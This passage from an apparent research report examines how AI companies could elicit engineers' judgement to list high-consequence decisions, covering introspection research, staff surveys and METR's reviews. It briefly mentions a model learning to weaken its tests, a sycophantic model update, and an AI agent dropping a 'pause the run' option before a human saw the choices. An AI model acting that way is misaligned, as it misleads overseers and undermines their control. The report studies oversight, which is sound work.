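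Five personas on one model are also closer to one expert consulted five times than to five experts. Lorenz and Fritz found that estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by only 0.5 after the personas saw the facilitator's summary. Estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. The personas' stated ranges were also unreliable, containing the true answer in only 39% to 80% of cases.

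Simulated panels seem most useful for trying out questions, filling in minor estimates and updating old ones. They are a poor choice for ranking decisions such as how closely to monitor AI agents, since the panel members might be the same model as the agents. They also cannot supply the tacit knowledge a company is trying to collect, which is what its engineers have noticed.

### What the numbers leave out

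Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model are all designed to produce numbers. They can show that an engineer thinks an update has a 40% chance of causing trouble, but not what she saw that made her think so. Experts usually write down reasons, but these tend to be short. Lorenz and Fritz found that the human experts' reasons in the ransomware study averaged 234 characters, about two sentences. They also sorted the reasons given by the human and simulated panels into eleven patterns. After allowing for the panel and the question, these patterns explained only about 2% of the remaining variation in the estimates.

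Suppose ten engineers estimate the chance that the company will have to withdraw the coding agent's update, before anyone has counted the weakened tests. Nine say 5% and Ruth says 40%. The average is 8.5% and the median is 5%. The company would probably go ahead with the release on either figure, and neither would show that only the hard tasks had improved.

In a Delphi study, the other nine might read in the facilitator's summary that one person "had a bad feeling about the numbers", but they would have no way to ask her why. In IDEA's discussion, they can ask her, but this helps only if somebody uses the discussion to find out about cues instead of arguing over percentages. The facilitator could borrow a probe from the critical decision method and ask Ruth what was on her screen just before she settled on 40%. Once she mentions the hard tasks, the others can check the same results themselves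 before giving their second estimates.

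## How accurate elicited judgement is

Ruth, the invented release tester, said she grew suspicious of an update because only the hard tasks had improved. That answer could be misleading in three ways. Something else on the screen may have made her suspicious. She might give a different account if interviewed again in six months. Or her account may be accurate and stable but her judgement poor, if a jump on hard tasks usually doesn't indicate a problem.

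Each possibility needs its own evidence. A tester could describe her cues perfectly, and give the same description a year later, even though the cues don't predict anything. Another could be right about nearly every update but wrong about how she reaches her judgements. For a list of high-consequence decisions, whether the judgement is right matters most and is also the hardest thing to check.

### Do experts report the cues they used?

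Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause and report it. They are right if the real cause was both noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. On this view, an engineer who explains her release decision is applying a general theory about such decisions to herself.

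Nisbett and Wilson cite an experiment on people who were afraid of snakes. The participants looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up at slides that signalled an electric shock, but never at slides of snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but thought they meant nothing. Yet their reported fear of snakes did not change. Nisbett and Wilson found that most experiments of this type likewise changed what people did without changing what they said about their feelings.

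Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that their evidence fitted "the most pessimistic view" of people's ability to report accurately on their own cognitive processes. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, quotes the line and treats the dispute that followed as typical of how polarised views on introspection are.

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) took the other side of that dispute. In its model, people can report what they were attending to if it is still in short-term memory or they can retrieve it later. They cannot report what they never attended to, and if an interviewer presses them, they will infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon thought the questions in many of the experiments called for this kind of inference. A participant can answer "why do you suppose you took more shock than average?" without remembering anything. Other questions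 came too long after the event, or required people to explain why they had behaved differently from a group they had never met.

When people report their thoughts during a simple task, the reports match their behaviour very closely. In one card-sorting experiment, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. An earlier version of the experiment had seemed to show that people know more than they can say, because they sorted about 72% of the cards correctly but stated a correct rule only 48% of the time. There were only two piles, though, so a person with no idea would be right half the time. If *k* is the share of trials on which people knew the answer, then:

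*k* + (1 − *k*) / 2 = 0.718, so *k* = 0.436

That is close to the 48% of trials on which they stated a correct rule, so the extra successes were probably luck. An engineer whose hunches are better than her explanations may have tacit knowledge, but if she mostly chooses between "release" and "delay", her hunches may also be right by chance.

The two sides agree about some of what people can report. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they were attending to, what they felt and what they planned, and Ericsson and Simon point out that these are the things people can report according to their own model. Problems arise when people are asked why they did something. The agreement supports the critical decision method's practice of asking people what they were seeing, but some of its other probes do less well by Ericsson and Simon's criteria.

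| Probe | What the expert has to do | Value as a record of the moment |
|---|---|---|
| What were you seeing and hearing? | Remember something she attended to | Good, if the interview is soon |
| What was your aim? | Remember a plan | Good, if the interview is soon |
| Did it remind you of an earlier case? | Remember a thought | Uncertain, since the case may occur to her only now |
| What would have happened if you had not acted? | Work it out | None |
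| What would somebody in their first year have done? | Work it out | None |

The last two drew some of the most useful answers from Ruth. She predicted that customers would have liked the faulty update, but she reasoned this out during the interview, so it is poor evidence of what she was thinking at the release meeting. It is still good evidence about updates, because she knows a lot about them, and that is enough for a company making a list of decisions.

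Nisbett and Wilson's work also suggests an easy check. They found that outside observers could identify the causes of people's behaviour about as accurately as the people themselves. An interviewer could describe Ruth's Monday to colleagues from another department, leave out her reasons, and ask what probably made her suspicious. If they name the same things she did, her account may be only the obvious explanation. They would be unlikely to guess that the medium tasks should have improved first.

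### What experts leave out

An accurate account can still be very incomplete. Ericsson and Simon expect this of experts in particular, because experts no longer attend to steps they have practised until they are automatic. This does not take long. In one memory experiment they review, people who had learned a list using linking words usually mentioned the links when asked, but people who practised for ten extra rounds mentioned them less often.

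*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured such omissions among surgeons. The researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut into the throat that lets a patient breathe. They then compared what each surgeon had said with a list of 46 steps they had drawn up from structured interviews.

| Kind of step | Number on the full list | Average share left out |
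|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

In interviews, the same surgeons described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% when asked set questions. The questions increased the number of steps described by about half, but a single expert still missed about a third.

Interviewing several experts should reduce omissions. If three surgeons each mentioned 66% of the steps and their omissions were unrelated, all three would miss only about 4% of the steps (0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34). The real share is probably higher, because a step that has become automatic for one surgeon is likely to be automatic for the others. A step that every expert leaves out also never gets onto the full list, so the true rate of omission may be higher than the study could detect.

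Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, estimate that experts generally omit about 70% of the decisions when they describe a complex task. It would be a mistake to treat this figure as a constant, because the surgeons' 73% comes from three people and five decisions, and any such percentage depends on how finely the analyst divides up the task. It seems safer to conclude that experts omit decisions more easily than actions. For example, an engineer who describes how she approves an update will probably list the tests she runs, but may not mention when she decided to trust the results.

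### What the neonatal nurses knew

The best-known evidence that interviews can recover tacit knowledge comes from a neonatal intensive care unit. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published a study of nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, recount that the nurses could not at first explain how. When the researchers used the critical decision method to go through particular cases with them, the nurses described 70 cues, 25 of which were missing from the medical and nursing literature of the time.

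A few of the cues the nurses reported were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. This is hard to explain on Nisbett and Wilson's account, because we would expect nurses who were only reporting plausible causes to repeat the textbook signs.

The count of 25 is evidence that the interviews found something new, but not that each new cue predicts infection. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, so the cues were not just beliefs held on one ward, though both groups could share a mistaken belief. Results for patients would be stronger evidence. Militello reports that a later programme she helped to create, which trained children's doctors to recognise sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), improved both recognition and patients' outcomes. The training used incidents from expert interviews, but it also included practice in a simulation centre, so it is hard to tell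 how much the interviews contributed.

An AI company could test a cue directly. Suppose it checks Ruth's observation that hard tasks took half the usual steps against last year's 60 updates. In this invented example, the cue appears in 10 updates, 6 of which turned out to be faulty, while only 3 of the other 50 were faulty. With fault rates of 60% when the cue is present and 6% when it is absent, the cue would be worth adding to the release checks, even if Ruth had reacted to something else.

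### Would a second interview give the same answer?

Repeated elicitations can give different results because the expert changes her account, two interviewers draw out different accounts, or two analysts interpret the same transcript differently. *Critical Incident Technique*, a toolkit entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists questionable reliability among the disadvantages of that technique, from which the critical decision method developed. It also warns that staff may be reluctant to take part when the interview could expose their performance to scrutiny. An engineer might well give a more careful account to someone who reports to her manager than to a colleague.

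Agreement between analysts can look better than it is. In the first study of fire commanders, the researchers classed over 80% of decisions as recognition. Suppose two analysts each apply that label to 80% of decision points at random, without reading the transcripts. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

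If two analysts agreed on 84% of the labels, and 68% agreement were expected by chance, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

For a list of decisions, it matters more whether the analysts mark the same moments as decision points. If one marks ten moments and another marks eight, with six in common, they have found twelve between them and agree on half. A company could measure this agreement by having two people mark the same handful of transcripts, and it should do so before it counts anything.

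Memory is a more serious problem. When psychologists tested the accounts people gave after finishing a task, they found substantial forgetting or fabrication in every task they tried. Those were laboratory exercises, and an engineer will remember a release that went wrong better than a list of puzzles. But she will also have discussed the release many times since, which may have changed how she remembers it.

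People are particularly bad at remembering that they changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the view they had defended. When researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students said they had held the new opinion all along. Similarly, someone who was talked out of supporting a release may sincerely recall having opposed it from the start.

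Knowing how things turned out distorts memory in much the same way. In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their estimates. People tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. This distortion affects the incidents interviewers most want to ask about, because everyone at the company knows how those incidents ended.

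A second interview does not solve this. The expert may repeat her first account because she now remembers the interview better than the incident, so the two accounts could agree and both be wrong. Records made before the outcome are more useful. Ruth's employer could look up which results she opened on Monday morning and what she wrote before the release meeting, which is more than a fire service can usually do. It could also ask testers to write one line before each release with their prediction and what prompted it.

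### When experience produces good judgement

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition and Klein its successes. They expected to disagree about when to trust intuition, but found that they mostly agreed. In their view, skilled intuition is a form of recognition that develops under two conditions. The environment has to have stable relationships between the available cues and what happens next, and people need to be able to learn those relationships through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

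Kahneman and Klein trust a fire commander's feeling that a building is about to collapse more than a trader's feeling that a share is about to rise, however sure the trader is, because a building in that state very likely gives some early sign of it. Public information is unlikely to reveal which share is about to rise, because if it did, the price would already have risen.

Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could tell who would do well. His assessments barely predicted how candidates performed at the training school, yet after learning this he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, so weak, repetitive evidence can be very convincing. An engineer who sees five good evaluation results may feel reassured even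 though all five tests reuse the same questions.

A person's expertise also varies by task, so calling someone an expert means little without naming the task. Auditors who are good at checking unpaid bills may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. An AI engineer who can tell within an hour that a training run is failing may have no particular skill at predicting how the finished model will affect a lonely user.

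People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected them. A head of research who senses that a project will fail, and so gives it little compute, may likewise help cause the failure that seems to confirm the judgement. Users' ratings of the sycophantic GPT-4o update were misleading in a different way, because they rewarded the sycophancy.

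### Failing runs and rare catastrophes

A failing training run offers some of the best conditions for learning in AI development. After someone intervenes, the team can see within hours or days whether the run has recovered. Most engineers will have watched many small runs go wrong before they watch a large one do so. Unlike nurses, they can also go back to a saved checkpoint and try the other choice. This is too expensive at the largest scale, so engineers have to hope that what they learned on small runs carries over.

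This applies only to runs that fail visibly. A model that is learning to weaken its tests may have an excellent training curve, so an engineer can watch many such curves without learning to recognise the problem.

Experts get almost no feedback on their estimates of rare catastrophes. Suppose a company has made 20 major releases without a catastrophe, and that one engineer had put the risk at 1 in 1,000 per release and another at 1 in 100. The chance of such a record is 98% (0.999²⁰) under the first estimate and 82% (0.99²⁰) under the second. The estimates differ by a factor of ten, but the record is only about 1.2 times as likely under the first, and both engineers will probably feel that experience has confirmed their estimate. Even a risk of 14% per release would leave a 5% chance of 20 releases without a catastrophe.

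This is a problem for elicitation, because interviewers who follow Klein and MacGregor look for unusual cases. That works well in medicine because some doctors specialise in a rare problem and see far more of it than their colleagues. Nobody can specialise in catastrophic AI releases in this way. Near misses are the closest substitute, but engineers learn from them only if the company notices them and tells its staff.

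### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Experts can badly misjudge their own work when they practise without the right comparison. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools on. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer with AI.

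These developers had years of practice and watched every task from start to finish. But a developer who does a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it, so their experience gave them no feedback on how AI changed their speed. This also gives reason to doubt surveys in which AI companies' staff estimate their own speed-up, including one at Anthropic that METR has criticised.

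METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which more recent models appear to speed developers up materially instead of slowing them down. It also explains why the trial's design no longer works well. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the raw results probably understate the speed-up. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

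The reversal makes it less likely that AI development meets Kahneman and Klein's other condition, a regular environment. A developer who had correctly learned in early 2025 that AI slowed her down on familiar code would have been wrong to rely on that a year later. Fire commanders can rely for decades on what they know about smoke, but an AI engineer's cues may need checking with every new generation of models. Any list of cues should therefore record which models they came from.

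### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Some go/no-go decisions depend on forecasts. Before starting a large training run, for example, a company has to judge how capable the model will be and whether its safeguards will be ready. Kahneman and Klein are pessimistic about long-range forecasting in general. They cite Philip Tetlock's research, in which highly educated political experts did no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

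The record on AI is a little more favourable to specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions). One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard.

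So knowing the field seems to have helped, which Tetlock did not find for politics. This is limited evidence, though, because it comes from one question in a period of unusually fast progress. Anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have come closer, whether or not they understood the reasons for it.

Both groups were wrong in the same direction. Averaging a panel's estimates removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that the whole panel shares. On this record, a company that prepared safeguards for the model its experts expected would have prepared for one weaker than the actual model.

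### Which decisions engineers can be expected to judge well

The table applies Kahneman and Klein's two conditions to decisions from earlier in the report. The last column is an inference from the kind of feedback engineers get, not a measurement of their accuracy.

| Decision | Feedback that engineers get | Judgement to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing or rolling back a run with an odd curve | Hours or days, with many smaller runs to learn from | Good on technical failure, poor on faults that leave the curve normal |
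| Accepting a better test score | About a day, if somebody reads the transcripts | Good |
| Changing the reward signal | Days for scores, perhaps months for side effects | Good on whether scores will rise, weak on what else the model will learn |
| Making a small update to a released model | Days for obvious faults, slow or absent for scattered harm | Fair |
| Launching a pre-training run | Months, and few cases in a career | Fair on whether the run will work, weak on how capable the model will be |
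| Dividing compute among teams | Distorted, because starved projects tend to fail | Doubtful |
| Reducing the monitoring of agents | Little, because the company sees less afterwards | Poor, and silence can look like success |
| Releasing a much more capable model | Partial for common harms, almost none for catastrophes | Poor on the chance of a catastrophe |

Some of an engineer's remarks deserve more weight than others. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to see that a situation fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise, but they also think experts are bad at telling which of their own intuitions are sound. An engineer who says "this is not how these models normally behave" is comparing the model with others she has seen, so her remark is a good reason to investigate. If she adds "but it will be fine", she is making a prediction that she may never have had the chance to test,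 so it is a weak reason to stop investigating.

The engineers' limits matter less for a list of high-consequence decisions than the table might suggest, because the list needs judgements of severity, reversibility, exposure and whether a problem would be noticed, rather than predictions of how often disasters happen. An engineer usually knows how long it takes to restore an old version, how many users a change reaches and what the dashboards fail to measure. A colleague can check most of those answers within a day. Engineers' judgements of severity are less reliable, particularly for harms that have never occurred, so it would be sensible to bring in people who know the harm itself, such as doctors or security specialists.

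Mechanical rules could improve on engineers' judgement for only some of the decisions they judge badly. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between expert judgement and mechanical rules, mostly in medicine and psychology. The rules did better in 63, the experts in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. But a rule needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that do not change too quickly. A company that ships dozens of small updates a year could probably build a rule to predict which updates it will have to withdraw, but it has no similar cases on which to base a rule for releasing a model unlike any before it.

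For those decisions, Kahneman and Klein both favour Klein's premortem. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that it went ahead and ended in disaster. Each spends two minutes writing down why, and then they read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. People seem to find more faults when they treat the failure as certain, and the exercise lets them voice doubts they might otherwise suppress once the organisation has decided. It does not measure how likely the disaster is, but an engineer who could not sensibly estimate the probability of a model being stolen may still write that nobody had checked who could copy the weights. The company can then add that decision to its list.

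## Asking staff inside AI companies and using their answers

As far as outsiders can tell, no AI company has systematically interviewed its engineers about which of their decisions would be worst to get wrong. Companies and researchers have mostly asked staff how much AI helps them and how soon it might do their jobs. These studies still show who agrees to talk and how easily a badly designed question can spoil the answers.

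### Interviews with AI researchers

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports eight open-ended interviews for Epoch AI. Six of the eight researchers doubted that AI would soon be able to carry out well-defined experiments and fix difficult bugs by itself. One called a 20–50% gain in productivity over five years an extremely optimistic upper bound. Pistillo and colleagues have since reported that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase.

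The researchers' descriptions of their own work have held up better. They seemed to spend little time planning and choosing hypotheses and far more time coding and debugging, but six of them stressed how much planning and choosing hypotheses mattered. A company that tried to identify its important decisions by measuring how researchers spend their time would therefore tend to miss them.

One researcher also described a problem that must have become much more common since. When an agent tries a method from a published paper and reports that it failed, the researcher has to decide whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake. Nobody formally signs off on this decision, but the wrong conclusion could end a promising line of research.

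For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The share among all 182 could be anywhere from 11%, if everyone who did not take part disagreed, to 97%, if they all agreed.

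Such a low response rate is a bigger problem for ranking decisions than for finding them. One engineer who describes a dangerous decision is enough to make it a candidate, whatever the other 157 think. But its rank could change a good deal if only the most worried people take part.

Answers also depended on where people worked. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics were more sceptical. One participant said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, risk looking like crackpots. Company researchers said that their leaders encouraged such conversations, and sceptics pointed out that those companies have investors to impress. Former staff could help a company's current staff spot their shared assumptions when drawing up a list of decisions.

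### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic has used its employees' answers as safety evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

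METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same unanimous answer as sixteen who thought it was 1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

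The framing may also have nudged people towards a low answer. In the survey's title, Anthropic named the safety level it was trying to rule out, and in the opening it told staff that their answers would be a main input to that decision. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR suggested using more neutral wording, surveying more people, and describing how long each person had used the model.

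Five of the 16 participants initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. If any of the other eleven had chosen "unlikely" because they misread the question, the follow-up would have missed it. Similarly, a company that questioned only the engineers who named inconvenient decisions would shorten its list of decisions.

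METR rated the small sample, the framing and the follow-up as minor issues. It was more concerned about the coarse scale and about whether staff can accurately judge AI's effect on their work. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

### Self-reported speed and METR's assessment

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who reported a 50% gain in productivity from Claude, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. In March 2026, 130 employees gave a median estimate that a newer model made them four times as productive. The Decoder reported that Anthropic considered this slightly high. By October, the average estimate in informal Slack polls was about 12 times, double what staff had said a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express'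 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The October figure comes from METR's 11-week assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of evidence, which includes about 15 interviews with key staff and internal surveys of each team, as well as test scores and data on training. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

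Twelve and two could both be right, because an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for chips or for a colleague's decision. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. In a separate survey by METR (2026), its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR suspects that its staff had in mind its earlier findings, including those of its developer trial, that people misjudge how much AI helps them. It might be worth telling engineers about such errors before asking them for estimates.

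The staff also told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not by contributing on its own. Test scores could not have shown this. Engineers can probably describe how AI takes part in their work more reliably than they can judge how much difference it makes, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask them about decisions.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 9 November 2026, the company said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can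 be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

The decision therefore rested on a forecast, and people had to judge whether the forecast was strong enough. In its statement to investors, Anthropic did not say whose expectations these were, how confident those people were or how much they disagreed. If the company had used the IDEA protocol, it could have published the range of its staff's estimates without revealing technical secrets.

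UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic had acknowledged in an earlier filing that it did not always recognise acceleration at once. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration under way. Whether the company has crossed one of its own thresholds is therefore a high-consequence decision, because a late answer could delay any safeguards that depend on it.

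### Chan and colleagues' survey of high-stakes decisions

Chan and colleagues propose asking researchers how AI contributed to decisions such as launching a training run or dividing compute among teams. For each decision or type of decision, the researcher would tick any of these statements that apply:

- AI produced the options that people chose from.
- AI supplied analysis that informed the decision.
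- AI drafted the documents.
- People adopted AI's recommendation without significant changes.
- AI raised a concern that changed the decision.

The researcher would also rate how crucial AI's involvement was, and describe how people oversaw it.

Suppose an engineer wants to scale up a reinforcement learning run, and an AI agent has prepared three options, an analysis and a memo. She picks the second option, changes the number of chips, and ticks the first three statements. Her answers are honest, but they don't show that the agent had dropped a fourth option, pausing the run, before she saw the list. It would help to also ask her, "Which options did you consider that the AI had not offered?"

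Chan and colleagues suggest building the survey into existing approval procedures, such as the sign-off for a training run. People would answer while they still remembered the decision, and few would forget to reply. But the survey would miss decisions that don't already need approval, such as an engineer's change to the reward signal halfway through a run.

They acknowledge that the answers would be subjective, and that researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. The survey also would not show whether the decisions were good. Collecting the answers would be fairly easy, but they rate the survey's feasibility as low to moderate because a company must first define which decisions to track, a step they leave undone.

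### A proposal for identifying the decisions

The methods above could fill that gap. The following protocol is a proposal, and its numbers are estimates for a company with several hundred technical staff.

| Step | Staff taking part | Staff hours | Interviewer and analyst hours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read policies, approval records and incident reports | None | 0 | 40 | Decisions that leave a written trace |
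| 2. Critical decision interviews | 16 engineers, 2.5 hours each | 40 | 160 | Timelines, decision points and cues |
| 3. Task diagrams and short knowledge audits | 24 others, 1 hour each | 24 | 48 | Easy steps with severe consequences |
| 4. Premortems | Two groups of 8, 1 hour each | 16 | 8 | Decisions nobody has faced yet |
| 5. Merge duplicates and agree on wording | 2 engineers, 4 hours each | 8 | 40 | At most 40 candidates |
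| 6. Compare candidates in pairs | 60 people, 20 minutes each | 20 | 16 | A ranking for each team |
| 7. Rate invented cases | 20 engineers, 1.5 hours each | 30 | 24 | The weight each engineer gives to each cue |
| 8. Discuss disagreements using IDEA | 12 people, 3 hours each | 36 | 16 | A final list, with dissents |
| Total | | 174 | 352 | |

Two interviewers working full time would need a little over four weeks for the 352 hours, though scheduling would probably stretch the project to two or three months.

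The 16 engineers in step 2 would come from pre-training, post-training, safety testing and deployment, four from each, chosen by asking colleagues whom they would want beside them in a crisis. Each would spend two hours discussing a difficult incident and half an hour discussing a time when they delayed something and found nothing wrong. Two people would interview each engineer, and coding each incident for analysis would take about five hours, as in the fire study.

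In step 6, if each of the 60 people compares 39 of the 780 possible pairs, every pair gets three answers. Three answers are too few to settle any single pair, but enough for a rough overall ranking. At least 20 of the 60 people should have taken no part in the earlier interviews. The cases in step 7 would vary in whether a mistake would be severe, hard to undo, far-reaching and hard to notice. These four yes-or-no cues give 16 combinations, and repeating four of the combinations makes 20 cases.

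The company could also estimate how many decisions the interviews missed. Suppose it splits step 2 between two pairs of interviewers, who see eight engineers each and don't compare notes. If one pair finds 20 decisions and the other finds 18, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 12 = 30. Together they found 26, so about four are missing. The real number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that every decision is equally easy to find, and some will be hard for everyone to notice.

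An invented entry in the finished list might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Changing the reward signal while a run continues |
| Who makes it | One post-training engineer, about twice a week |
| If it is wrong | The model learns a habit that later training may not remove |
| Noticing | Weeks, unless somebody reads transcripts |
| Cue for a second look | Scores rise only on tasks that the change affects |
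| AI's part | An agent writes the change and the engineer approves it |
| Evidence | Five engineers, three separate incidents, models from 2026 |
| Dissent | Two of 12 would leave it out, because the company can return to an earlier checkpoint |

The company could then attach Chan and colleagues' questions to each entry, including decisions that need no formal approval. For a type of change that an engineer makes twice a week, it could ask about one in ten, chosen at random, so that people don't start answering without thinking.

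### Reporting on decisions reserved for humans

Pistillo and colleagues propose three measures of whether humans still control consequential go/no-go decisions. A company would report which decisions it reserves for humans and describe any case in which an AI agent made one of them anyway. It would also give its human approvers deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and report the share they overrode. Companies could report to the government or in their public safety reports, and independent assessors would check the results.

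The test has precedents. American airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they do not know. The test would give a company evidence that staff surveys cannot, because an executive who always approves the agents' suggestions may sincerely believe she considers each one.

Someone who rejects every proposal would score 100%, so the company should also report how many sound proposals people rejected. The score is also imprecise when the sample is small. If approvers reject 15 of 20 flawed proposals, the observed rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. A company launches only a few large training runs a year, so it could not slip 20 flawed proposals into real approvals. It would have to simulate approvals, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers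 behave differently when they suspect a test.

The usefulness of these measures depends on which decisions are on the list. A company could report a perfect record on three reserved decisions while AI agents made thirty others that mattered just as much. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the government develop a common set of consequential decisions so that companies report on the same ones. Interviewing staff at several companies would be a sensible first step in developing that set.

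### Why staff may not answer frankly

Staff may distort their answers to protect or improve their reputations. A researcher may play down AI's role in a decision to seem in charge of it, or exaggerate how useful AI was because colleagues admire people who work quickly. Engineers may also leave out decisions that make them look careless. An interviewer could ask what other people tend to get wrong, and then whether the same thing has ever happened to the interviewee.

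Commercial secrecy limits what staff can say and what outsiders can publish. METR's interviews at Anthropic left out particularly sensitive topics, and the company removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster (statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

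This argument partly applies to a list of decisions too, since a good description of when engineers change a reward signal might help a competitor. But a company can usually say that a decision is high consequence without explaining how staff make it. It could publish the names of the decisions and show the cues only to assessors.

Fear of reprisal is harder to deal with. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before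 safety. Korbak recalled hearing that the problem was how they communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. Either way, an OpenAI engineer invited to a confidential interview now has reason to wonder what she may say. Before any interviews, a company should tell staff in writing which topics they may discuss and with whom, and that taking part cannot count against them. A promise to keep names secret is not enough if staff are unsure whether the conversation itself breaks a rule.

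### Internal and outside interviewers

An internal interviewer knows the vocabulary, can look up the training curve an engineer mentions, and may hear details that the company would not share with an outsider. But the interviewer works for the people whose decisions the engineer may be criticising. An outsider has less to lose by recording an unwelcome answer and could compare several companies, but needs time to learn how each one works.

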